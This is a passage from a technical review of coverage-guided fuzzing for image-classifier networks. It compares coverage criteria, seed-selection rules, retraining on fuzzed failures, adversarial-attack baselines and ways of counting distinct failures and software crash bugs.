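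|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.62 | 48.10% | 48.82% |
| GTSRB | 1.19 | 65.00% | 83.10% |
| MNIST | 1.52 | 63.63% | about 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.03 | about 82% | 99.40% |

On SVHN, the two rules almost tied. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the house-number images produce no new coverage under either rule. But the iteration limit explains much of the result. If each iteration picks one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 starting images. Both rules reached more than three quarters of that maximum. A longer campaign could reveal a difference between them, and with class dispersion it would take little computing time.

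The high utilisation may come from taking seeds in turn, and probably doesn't come from the cap of 100. A fuzzer could stay within the cap and still spend the whole campaign on about 150 families, or 2% of the starting images in CIFAR-100. If the fuzzer instead worked through the queue in order, few families would reach the cap, because there are only two iterations per starting image on average.

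Vekariya and colleagues tested caps from 50 to 250, and utilisation changed by only about one percentage point in either direction. They conclude that having some cap matters more than its exact value. The result fits the other explanation just as well, since a cap that rarely applies will make little difference at any setting. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by running the same rotation with no cap. In a much longer campaign, some families would reach 100 mutations and the cap would start to matter.

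High utilisation also doesn't mean that a campaign has found many distinct faults. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier misreads every sign in thick fog. A fuzzer that adds fog to each of the 12,593 starting images would score 100% but reveal only that weakness. Another fuzzer might score 5% and reveal weaknesses to fog, glare and blur. Vekariya and colleagues leave sorting failures by kind of fault to future work.

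### Final coverage under different criteria

A slow criterion might be worth using if it led the fuzzer to behaviour that a fast one missed. To check, Vekariya and colleagues scored the failures from each campaign on all the criteria, including those that had not guided that campaign. The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-100. All scores are percentages except class dispersion, which is a distance.

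| Guide | Neuron | *k*-multisection | Boundary | Class dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test set) | 44.89 | 61.94 | 2.01 | 17.05 |
| Neuron coverage | 63.10 | 74.92 | 15.76 | 46.11 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 63.68 | 75.83 | 17.08 | 46.13 |
| Boundary coverage | 65.25 | 78.12 | 21.47 | 46.26 |
| Likelihood surprise | 65.60 | 78.85 | 22.71 | 46.22 |
| Distance surprise | 65.90 | 79.39 | 23.64 | 46.21 |
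| Mahalanobis surprise | 62.36 | 75.35 | 16.54 | 46.13 |
| Class dispersion | 66.21 | 79.83 | 24.43 | 46.20 |

Final coverage was broadly similar whichever criterion guided the campaign. The class-dispersion campaign scored higher on neuron coverage than the campaign guided by neuron coverage, in a nineteenth of the time. It also scored higher on *k*-multisection coverage than the campaign guided by that criterion, 79.83% against 75.83%.

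The word "similar" describes some columns better than others. The boundary scores range from 15.76% to 24.43%, so the best campaign reached over 50% more boundary regions than the worst. On MNIST, the likelihood surprise scores range from 20.1% to 41.0%. A campaign that collects more failures also has more chances to fill sections and buckets, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from the quality of the guidance.

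The class-dispersion scores are the most uniform, but they are a poor measure of variety. An image that the network assigns to another class is usually far from the centre of its correct class, so almost any collection of failures scores high.

On the surprise criteria, the failures found by fuzzing sometimes scored lower than the original test set. For distance surprise, SVHN's original test set covered 85.9% of the buckets, while the failures from the seven campaigns covered between 47.9% and 60.9%. The original images vary from ordinary to unusual and so spread over the range, whereas the failures may all fall in one part of it. The failures should therefore be added to the original test set rather than replace it.

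Vekariya and colleagues call the shared rise in scores "cross-coverage" and explain it by the way a network's neurons interact, so that raising one measure raises others too. Alternatively, the scores may have risen together because the criteria had little influence on the campaigns. The fuzzer sets failures aside, so it uses coverage only to choose whether to keep a mutant that the network still classifies correctly. In the 2025 campaign on MNIST with neuron coverage, Vekariya and colleagues recorded 14,129 failures in 15,000 iterations. If each iteration tested one mutant and the fuzzer treated failures in the same way, it used coverage to choose whether to keep only 871 images. Seven different criteria would then produce similar campaigns because they affected so few of the fuzzer's choices.

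Vekariya and colleagues also used coverage to decide when to stop. They chose 15,000 iterations because the scores had levelled off by then and they expected fewer and fewer new failures. But on CIFAR-100, the *k*-multisection campaign levelled off four points below the class-dispersion campaign's score on the same measure, so the mutations could produce behaviour that it had not reached.

### Retraining on the failures

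Testers often want failures to improve the network. Vekariya and colleagues therefore retrained each network using only the failures from campaigns with one criterion, then tested it on failures from campaigns with the other criteria. They also ran the retrained network on the original test set to check whether it had become worse at ordinary images.

| Dataset | Gain in points | Accuracy on failures before | After | Failures |
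|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.78 | 2.66% | 89.44% | 163,327 |
| SVHN | 61.51 | 7.12% | 68.63% | 261,509 |
| GTSRB | 76.81 | 1.13% | 77.94% | 190,984 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.05 | 0.39% | 85.44% | 923,289 |

The average gain was 77.53 points, and the choice of criterion made little difference. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of 0.37 points, but on CIFAR-100 it rose by about 3.6 points.

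The failure totals almost certainly combine several campaigns, although the paper does not state which ones. A single CIFAR-100 campaign would have to find about 62 failures per iteration to reach 923,289. Even averaged over all 21 set-ups, the total comes to 2.9 failures per iteration, so one iteration must sometimes test several mutants. That is plausible in a fuzzer based on DeepHunter, which works in batches. On MNIST, dividing the total by 21 gives about 7,800 failures per campaign, well below the 12,868 to 14,129 in the 2025 experiments. Dividing it by the seven set-ups that used Equalized Sampling gives about 23,300, well above that range. The totals therefore can't show how many failures one campaign found or which criterion found the most per hour.

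The accuracies before retraining are also odd. The original network should score zero on its own failures, but on SVHN it got 7.12% of them right, or about 18,600 images. Rounding the pixel values when saving the images could have changed some of the network's answers, but the paper doesn't explain this.

A more serious problem is that the retraining images and the evaluation images come from the same starting seeds. With Equalized Sampling, campaigns on CIFAR-100 produced failures from up to 99.40% of the starting images. If two campaigns with different criteria each reached that level, at least 98.8% of the starting images would have failures in both sets. A network might be retrained on a foggy picture of a bicycle from the first set and then tested on a blurred picture of the same bicycle from the second. A correct answer on the blurred picture is weak evidence that the network can handle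 a bicycle it has never seen.

The original test set has the same weakness, because every retraining image is an altered copy of a test image and has the same label. This could help a retrained network keep its accuracy on the test set. Vekariya and colleagues nevertheless treat the set as an independent check because they did not retrain on it directly.

This overlap cannot fully explain the improvement on CIFAR-100. The fuzzer started only from the 7,400 images that the network already classified correctly. To score above 74%, the retrained network had to get some of the other 2,600 right, and none of those had an altered copy in the retraining data. The improvement is therefore better evidence of real learning than the absence of a drop on the other datasets. It could still come from the extra training itself rather than from the use of fuzzed images.

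#### Seed rules compared with criteria

Vekariya and colleagues then averaged each seed rule's retraining results over the criteria to separate the rule's effect from the criterion's. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the failures rose by 84.05 points with Equalized Sampling, 77.40 with DeepHunter's rule and only 23.95 with TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's rule also reduced accuracy on the original test set by 42.77 points, from 74% to about 31%, while Equalized Sampling raised it by 3.42.

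The seed rule mattered far more than the criterion, but mainly because TensorFuzz's rule performed so badly. DeepHunter's rule and Equalized Sampling performed similarly on MNIST and GTSRB, and DeepHunter's was slightly better on SVHN. The result agrees with Xie and colleagues' conclusion that choosing seeds for diversity works better than favouring recent ones.

Vekariya and colleagues attribute TensorFuzz's result to a lack of variety in the failures it found. On CIFAR-100, these came from only about 760 of the 7,400 starting images, so a network retrained on them could easily overfit, learning those particular images at the expense of everything else. This is a convincing explanation of the large drop on the original test set.

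However, the size of the effect is uncertain because the retraining and evaluation data overlap in their starting images. A rule that uses more starting images also puts copies of more of them in the retraining data, which makes the evaluation images more familiar to the network. Equalized Sampling would therefore have an advantage even if retraining on its failures did not help the network with other images. A cleaner experiment would divide the starting images into two halves before fuzzing, retrain on failures from one half, and test on failures from the other.

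Several of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The gain on CIFAR-100 is 85.05 points in one place and 84.05 in another. The largest drop in accuracy on an original test set is 2.35 points in the introduction but 3.1 in the results. The description of the method mentions tests on the failures of five other criteria, but setting aside one of the seven leaves six. On MNIST, an accuracy of 98.98% would give 9,898 starting seeds, not the reported 9,860, which matches the 98.60% accuracy in the 2025 experiments. None of these discrepancies would change the main rankings, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

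### The missing unguided campaign

All 21 set-ups for each dataset used a coverage criterion, so the experiment can show that class dispersion is a faster guide than *k*-multisection coverage, but not that either is better than no guide. An unguided fuzzer would skip the coverage calculation and might also produce a failure in most iterations.

An unguided control would have been easy to add, for instance by keeping correctly classified mutants at random, at the same rate as a guided campaign. Similar coverage and retraining gains would have meant that the criteria contributed nothing. If the control had done clearly worse, the similarity between the seven guided campaigns would suggest that they all provided useful guidance.

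*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) describes an experiment with such a control. It tested neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules. The random and guided searches used the same seeds, mutations, validity checks and number of queries, and differed only in how they chose which mutants to continue from. Guided search did better in all nine pairings of dataset and model. In one pairing, on pictures of simple shapes, guided search scored 12.68% and random search 1.13%.

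That elevenfold difference would make guidance worthwhile even if guided queries took up to about eleven times as long, provided the extra failures were equally varied. But the guidance combined five signals, including how close a mutant was to changing the answer, whether it broke one of the system's rules, and novelty, which was the signal most like coverage. The result is good evidence that guidance can help a fuzzer, but it doesn't show that a coverage criterion alone would help in fuzzing an image classifier.

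Vekariya and colleagues' advice to use one of the fast criteria holds whether all seven are equally useful or none of them helps, because a slower criterion would take more time for no extra benefit.

### From small photographs to large ones

The largest network in the experiment was VGG-16, running on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Vekariya and colleagues argue that CIFAR-100 can stand in for larger problems because its 100 classes are varied and they used all of them, whereas many studies save time by using only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This is a fair argument about the number of classes, but it does not cover larger images or newer, much larger networks.

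Fuzzing at that scale is possible. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* notes that Xie and colleagues applied DeepHunter to ImageNet networks to show that it could scale. It remains uncertain whether the differences between criteria would stay the same, and Guo and colleagues list how well methods generalise across tasks and models among the field's open problems.

Class dispersion's lead of about 20 minutes over the other two fast criteria on small images could become much larger on ImageNet, because the other two would need far more memory. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the final layer has 1,000 numbers. Class dispersion would store 1,000 centres of 1,000 numbers each, or 1 million numbers. Mahalanobis surprise would need a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for every class, or about 1 billion numbers. Likelihood surprise would also need about 1 billion, to store the vectors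 of roughly a million training images. At four bytes per number, class dispersion would take up 4 MB and each of the others about 4 GB, which is half the memory of the graphics card in the experiment.

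## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more failures

The FuzzInsight experiment does not show whether coverage helps at all. Other researchers have tested this by deliberately changing coverage, by comparing it with the quality of many networks, or by replacing it with a search for wrong answers. Most of their results count against criteria that treat neurons one at a time, but few of the experiments closely resemble a fuzzing campaign.

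### Why coverage and failures rise together

Under most coverage criteria, adding an input can raise coverage but never lower it. If a network misclassifies 5% of images, a set of 100 images will contain about 5 failures and a set of 1,000 about 50. The larger set will usually cover more neurons too, so coverage and failures rise together even if coverage is unrelated to which images fail. A fair test therefore has to compare sets of the same size.

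Comparing test sets of equal size is not enough to show that higher coverage finds more failures, because unfamiliar inputs can also raise both coverage and the number of failures. A heavily distorted image tends to produce unusual activations, which count as new coverage, and the network is more likely to get it wrong.

Yuan and colleagues tested how strongly these two factors affect the scores. They made thousands of copies of 100 test images, adding faint random noise, and compared them with the 10,000 different photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows how much coverage each set added to the training data's coverage on a ResNet50 network.

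| Criterion | 10,000 photographs | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Boundary | 0% | 1.75% | 4.85% |
| Top-*k* patterns, *k* = 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The 100,000 copies scored highest on all the older criteria in the table, although they come from only 100 photographs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that scores on these criteria depend more on the number of inputs than on their variety. The results for top-*k* patterns fit this conclusion, since every image counted as new. But *k*-multisection coverage depended far more on the noise than on the number of copies. It rose by 18 points when the photographs were replaced with the same number of noisy copies, and by only 1.4 more when there were ten times as many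 copies.

A second test separated unfamiliar inputs from failures. It used two adversarial attacks, which are methods for calculating a small change to an image that makes the network answer wrongly. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest such change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps along the gradient and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. Yuan and colleagues applied both attacks to 1,000 test images but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same, so none of the resulting images were failures.

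With the Carlini-Wagner changes, these harmless images, which did not fool the network, raised boundary coverage on ResNet50 by 3.33 points. That is almost as much as the 3.94 points added by a much larger set of successful attacks made from the training images. With PGD, the harmless images added nothing, while the successful attacks added 13.83 points. A rise in boundary coverage can therefore be a sign of failures, but this depends heavily on how the tester altered the images.

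### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the number of images fixed and changed the coverage. Each of their 2,095 test sets began as 100 images with every class equally represented. They then altered the images with the Carlini-Wagner attack or PGD, with an extra term in the attack's objective:

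attack objective + λ × (sum over layers of the distance between the layer's activations and a perfectly even spread)

Evening out the activations tends to raise neuron coverage because it activates nearly inactive neurons. Suppose four neurons in a layer output 8, 1, 1 and 0. Harel-Canada and colleagues scale each layer to run from 0 to 1, which gives 1, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, so only one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.2. If the term changes the outputs to 4, 3, 2 and 1, they scale to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and three neurons exceed the threshold. Averaged over eight networks, the term raised neuron coverage at this threshold by 17.2% of its original value.

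The attacks then became less successful. The table gives the average share of altered images that fooled the network at each weight λ.

| Weight λ | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They measured naturalness with two standard scores that a separate image network calculates. For the spread of answers, they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology that is 1 when all classes are equally common. If a network that classifies the ten digits answered "4" half the time and "9" the other half, the evenness would be ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30.

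They calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage for each property and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes, which tends to reduce their variety.

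This is good evidence that raising neuron coverage for its own sake can make a test set worse, but weaker evidence that coverage is a bad guide for a fuzzer. The attack can change the image only slightly, and with a larger λ, more of that change goes to raising coverage and less to fooling the network. Attacks could therefore become less successful even if images with high coverage were no harder to misclassify. A fuzzer such as DeepHunter doesn't face this trade-off, because it mutates at random and uses coverage only to choose which mutants to keep.

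The results also varied between networks. On a 56-layer ResNet, five of the eight correlations between coverage and successful attacks were moderately positive, from 0.52 to 0.59. On a five-layer fully connected digit classifier, seven of the eight were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not claim it is useless. They compare their result with earlier work in which Inozemtseva and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation between code coverage and defects in ordinary software.

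### Correlations across many networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the inputs each attack produced, which gave them 100 networks. They measured each network's coverage on a test set and its robustness using the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest input change that could fool the network, and the Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

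They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of networks ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means that both measures rank the networks identically, and 0 means that the pairs are evenly split.

The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly easier to fool. At −0.29, the two measures rank roughly 65% of pairs in opposite orders. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10 correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak.

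However, this comparison has little bearing on how to guide a fuzzer. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks, so the coverage scores partly reflect how each network is built. A fuzzer tests one network and has to pick whichever of two mutants is more likely to lead to a failure. A criterion could help with that choice even if it ranked whole networks badly.

Their second comparison comes closer to how testers use coverage. They calculated how much the attack images raised each coverage score and how much robustness changed after retraining. The two changes were uncorrelated, except that top-*k* neuron coverage was negatively correlated with the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. With only 33 or 42 retrained networks per dataset, though, τ had to be stronger than about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a weak benefit.

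Some correlations also changed direction depending on the architecture. GoogLeNet networks, which have wider layers, often gave the opposite results to LeNet and VGG. A criterion that works on one type of network may therefore need to be tested again on another.

Later work found much the same. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, repeated the cycle of generating tests and retraining, as a developer would, and confirmed that network quality did not rise steadily with the coverage of the retraining data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several structural criteria and concluded that many were insensitive to both a test set's variety and its ability to detect defects.

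One likely reason is that failures occur almost everywhere. Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into regions, and Dong and colleagues cite research that found adversarial examples throughout these regions. If failures are about as common in regions the fuzzer has already covered as in new ones, reaching a new region does not make it more likely to find a failure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports finding failures after neuron coverage had reached 100%, when the score could no longer guide the search.

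### The case for NLC and the objections to it

Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, NLC, which measures how neurons in a layer vary together, did better in their tests. The 10,000 photographs scored higher than both sets of noisy copies. On ResNet50, the harmless Carlini-Wagner images scored 0.13, the ordinary test set 1.0 and the successful attacks 2.4, so unfamiliar images did not automatically score higher.

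Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide fuzzing. Each campaign started from 1,000 test images and ran for 10,000 iterations or six hours, whichever came first. On ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fuzzing with NLC found more failures than random mutation or any other criterion they tested. *k*-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage did particularly badly. Yuan and colleagues explain that modern networks rescale their activations between layers, so random mutations rarely push a neuron past a threshold and the fuzzer gets almost no feedback. Distance surprise was so slow that the fuzzer managed only a few mutations per image in six hours.

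This is some of the best evidence in favour of coverage, because it includes an unguided control and a network for large photographs. But the control differed from the guided campaigns in two ways besides its lack of guidance. In each iteration, a guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations to find one that raised coverage and stayed within limits on how far an image may change. The random fuzzer always accepted its first mutation and had no such limits. The guided fuzzer's extra attempts probably helped it, but the random fuzzer could distort its images further, which should have made wrong labels easier to produce. A cleaner control would use the same limits and number of mutations, and keep mutants at random.

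Kim and colleagues accept that the fuzzing experiment was properly designed, but they criticize NLC as a measure of test sets. To measure how much the order of the tests affects the score, they shuffled each test set 20 times and compared the highest and lowest results.

| Network | Largest drop, CIFAR-10 | Largest drop, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
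| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

On ImageNet, then, a tester cannot rely on a difference of a few per cent between two NLC scores. This is less serious for fuzzing, because a fuzzer only has to check whether the latest mutant adds coverage, and its results already vary with the order of random choices.

Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the NLC score, because activations there vary much more than in earlier layers. In these networks, NLC therefore mostly measures the last layer, although it is meant to combine information from every layer. This suggests a version that saves memory by storing only the last layer's covariance matrix, which takes up 4 MB for an ImageNet classifier. These experiments did not test whether that version would guide a fuzzer equally well.

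Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues ranked the test sets. Yuan and colleagues assumed that noisy copies are less varied than different photographs, and that harmless adversarial changes add little to a test set. Kim and colleagues argue that a network can respond differently to copies that look the same to a person. On CIFAR-10, copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full test set. But repeating every image in a set 100 times leaves the average unchanged, so this measure can't detect repetition. The result shows that 100 images can represent the test set well by this measure, and Yuan and colleagues' ranking remains plausible.

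To evaluate the harmless changes, Kim and colleagues built 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and counted how many each test set exposed. The original CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44, and a version with harmless adversarial changes exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it suggests that they have some value. They lie closer to the borders between classes, where a small fault in the network is more likely to change the answer.

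The 2026 retest includes ImageNet networks but uses only fixed test sets. It doesn't show whether NLC's advantage over random mutation holds in new fuzzing campaigns or on image models much larger than ResNet50.

### Searching directly for wrong answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that variety is the wrong thing to search for. A large program can fail in many places and for many reasons, so a tester who doesn't know where the bugs are has reason to explore widely. For a classifier, the tester knows exactly what a failure looks like, namely that some wrong label gets a higher score than the correct one. The fuzzer can therefore measure how close each mutant is to failing:

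margin = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

If a mutant has a higher margin than its parent, the fuzzer should continue from it, even if it activates no new neurons. The first part of DLFuzz's objective works similarly, but DLFuzz adds a reward for coverage.

A fuzzer can calculate the margin by running the network on every mutant. It can also estimate the margin from a gradient:

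margin of mutant ≈ margin of original + (change to the pixels) · (gradient at the original)

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass for each original image, and each mutant then needs only a quick multiplication. The estimate is accurate only for small changes. The formula also directly gives the best change within a small distance, so the fuzzer does not need to guess. PGD repeats this step several times, using the network's loss in place of the margin.

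In the comparison, each method altered every test image in five rounds and kept the version it ranked highest in each round. Natural transformations included rotation, blur and brightness. For small changes, the methods without gradients chose from 140 random samples. A VGG-16 network had 67.73% accuracy on CIFAR-100 before any alteration. The table gives its accuracy afterward, and lower accuracy means more failures.

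| Guide | Natural, round 1 | Natural, round 5 | Small, round 1 | Small, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, from running the network | 3.10% | 0.01% | 66.05% | 59.97% |
| Loss, estimated from the gradient | 47.39% | 13.89% | 36.42% | 2.06% |
| Difference from the original's activations | 7.33% | 0.77% | 67.73% | 67.60% |
| Neuron coverage | 13.66% | 4.51% | 67.75% | 67.67% |

The directed methods did best for both kinds of change, provided that the tester chose the right method. The gap was even wider for natural transformations on LeNet-5. After five rounds, the network still classified 77.66% of images correctly when the rounds were guided by neuron coverage, compared with 0% when they were guided by the margin.

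For natural transformations, however, the comparison is unfair to coverage. The margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so ranking by margin always selects a failure if the candidates include one. The experiment shows that coverage is a poor way to recognise a failure, but an ordinary fuzzer recognises failures by checking the label of every mutant, so it would have found the same first-round failures under any criterion.

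The results for small changes are much stronger evidence for directed search. In the first round, the best of 140 random changes turned about 2.5% of the correctly classified images into failures, and the gradient method turned about 46%. Testing 140 random changes takes 140 forward passes, while a gradient step takes the equivalent of about four, counting the backward pass as two and including another forward pass to check the result. For the same computation, the gradient method therefore found over 600 times as many failures. No coverage criterion in these experiments produced a gain nearly as large.

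#### The cost of an attack beside a campaign

The fastest CIFAR-100 campaign in the FuzzInsight experiment took 126 minutes. By a rough calculation, a five-step PGD attack on the same 7,400 starting images and the same graphics card would take about 80 seconds. Each step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, so with a final check the attack needs about 16 passes per image, or 118,400 in total. One forward pass through VGG-16 on a 32 × 32 image takes about 0.6 billion operations. The card can perform at most about 9 trillion operations per second, and the estimate assumes only a tenth of that speed.

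It would produce at most one failure per image, whereas a fuzzing campaign can produce several. Other attacks are also much slower. Dong and colleagues needed 540 GPU hours to attack four VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods at three settings each. If they attacked all 60,000 images every time, each attempt took 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds per iteration in the fastest fuzzing campaign, although the hardware was different. All the attacks in the study took 1,810 GPU hours, but computing coverage and the other measures took 4,150.

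### Many failures of the same kind

A fast attack can still be a poor way to find different failures. PGD makes every image fail by adding faint noise, so thousands of successful attacks may show only that the network is sensitive to noise, and nothing about how it handles fog or rotation. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a tester who relies on adversarial examples may miss ordinary but difficult images that no attack can generate.

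Directed search also favours the easiest wrong answer. If a network's second choice for most images of a 4 is "9", raising the margin will usually make it answer "9", even if other mutations could make it answer "1" or "7". In the earlier example of a network with six kinds of failure, a method that made only the most common kind more likely would find many more failures but hardly any new kinds.

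Wang and colleagues counted the images that failed but did not sort the failures into kinds, so their results cannot show how serious this is. They accept that variety matters for some purposes. For example, if all the tests came from one group of people, a network's poor performance on other groups could go unnoticed.

A tester can add some variety to a directed search by choosing the wrong answers in advance. Some attacks can target a particular label, so the tester could try to turn each 4 into a 0, then a 1, and so on. On CIFAR-100, targeting all 99 wrong labels for each of the 7,400 images would take about 130 minutes by the same rough calculation, nearly the same as the fastest fuzzing campaign. With 1,000 classes, each image would need 999 attacks. The tester could also apply fog, rotation and blur first, then use gradients to make small changes. Wang and colleagues similarly combined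 both kinds of change, using the gradient only for small ones, and reduced VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 0.02% or less by the third round.

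## Counting distinct failures and checking that they are real

A high failure count can mislead because many of the failures may share one cause, and some may not be mistakes. The mutation may have changed the right answer or produced an image that nobody can read. Fuzzing ordinary software also produces repeated failures, but there researchers can compare their counts with the bugs that developers later fixed.

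### Crashes and bugs in software

Testers usually group crashes by coverage profile or by call stack. AFL compares coverage profiles, which consist of the branch transitions in each crashing run. Stack hashing compares call stacks, which list the functions that had started but not finished when the program crashed. It treats two crashes as the same bug if the most recent functions match, usually the last three to five.

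*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) shows how stack hashing can miscount bugs. Suppose two parts of a program call the same faulty function, which damages a piece of text and causes a crash two calls later. Comparing the last three functions on the call stack correctly gives one bug, but comparing the last five gives two because the callers differ. Comparing only the last two could merge this bug with another that crashes in the same place.

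To measure the error, Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, a utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs, in repeated 24-hour campaigns. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. They then built 812 later versions of the program, spanning years of bug fixes, and ran every input on each. If a code change stopped an input from crashing the program, they attributed the input to the bug that the change fixed. They checked by hand that each change fixed only one bug.

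| Way of counting | Bugs counted | Overcount |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage profiles | 57,044 | Over 6,300 times |
| Stack hashes | 595 | 66 times |
| Fixes in the code | 9 | None |

The table leaves out 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version. It also pools crashes from many campaigns, while AFL removes duplicates only within each campaign. But even in a single campaign, one bug could account for about 500 "unique" crashes.

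Stack hashes could also hide bugs, because about 16% of them matched crashes from more than one bug. One rare bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with crashes from other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded both inputs and missed the bug.

The overcount also affected a comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly more bugs (*p* = 0.066). Every campaign found the same three bugs, each with over 10,000 crashing inputs, and none found all nine. Similarly, in the example of a network with six kinds of failure, the most common kind accounted for most of the failures.

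One program isn't enough to establish how much AFL typically overcounts, but it clearly does overcount. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) also rejects AFL's count as too high and uses stack traces instead, but warns that they fail when the crash corrupts the stack. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a more precise tool, RETracer, which works backwards from a crash to the instruction that produced the bad value.

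### Substitutes for a bug count

When a neural network labels a 4 as a 9, the answer depends on weights throughout the network, and no single weight is the mistake. Developers usually correct a network by retraining it, which changes many weights and many answers at once. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021), retraining on one group of similar failures also corrected over a quarter of the failures in other groups. A tester therefore can't remove exactly one fault from a network the way Klees and colleagues did from the program cxxfilt.

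Guo and colleagues found that the number of failures within a given budget was still the most common measure of error detection. Researchers who also want to measure variety can use four main substitutes for a bug count.

| Measure | What the tester counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting seeds | Original images that led to a failure | One weakness can affect every seed, and one seed can reveal several |
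| Class pairs | Combinations of correct and wrong label | Blur and rotation may both turn a 4 into a "9" for different reasons |
| Feature distance | How far apart the failures' feature vectors lie | Very different images can fail for the same reason |
| Clusters | Dense groups of similar failures | Rare kinds may have too few examples to form a group |

A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes an image's content, usually taken from a layer of a separate, already trained network.

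A count of class pairs ignores how evenly the failures are spread over them. Entropy takes this into account. If a share *p*ᵢ of the failures belongs to pair *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The result is in bits, and 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy.

Suppose run A finds 1,000 failures in three class pairs, split 900, 50 and 50, and run B finds 200 failures, ten in each of 20 class pairs. The entropy of the distribution over class pairs is 0.9 × 0.152 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.57 bits for A and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits for B.

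| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 200 | A |
| Class pairs | 3 | 20 | B |
| Entropy | 0.57 bits | 4.32 bits | B |
| Equivalent number of equally common kinds | 1.5 | 20 | B |
| Starting seeds | At most 1,000 | At most 200 | A, if it used more than 200 |
| Average feature distance | Probably low | Probably high | Probably B |
| Clusters | Depends on the settings | Depends on the settings | Either |

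B probably has the higher average distance because two failures picked at random share a class pair only about 5% of the time in B, compared with 81% in A. Either one could have more clusters, because clustering programs often require a minimum group size and treat everything else as noise. If the minimum were 15 and the class pairs lay far apart, none of B's groups of ten would count, and B would score zero although it found more kinds of confusion.

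Entropy can also mislead when used alone. Suppose run C finds all of B's failures and another 1,000 in one of the same pairs. Its entropy is only 1.30 bits, equivalent to 2.5 kinds, although it covers the same pairs as B. A tester should therefore also report the number of pairs, and compare samples of equal size. *XMutant* (2025), which tests a fuzzer that uses explanations of a network's decisions to guide mutations, compared coverage scores on equal samples of 50 failures per class. One baseline, DeepXplore, produced only 44 failures from 2,000 seeds, so the comparison used all of them.

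### Clusters as estimates of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to make clusters correspond to faults. They worked with ordinary images that a network misclassified, from both its training and test data, and grouped them in four steps:

1. A VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet converts each image into 512 features.
2. The researchers add the correct class and the predicted class as two more features.
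3. A program called UMAP compresses the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions while keeping similar images close together.
4. A clustering program called HDBSCAN finds the dense groups and sets scattered images aside as noise.

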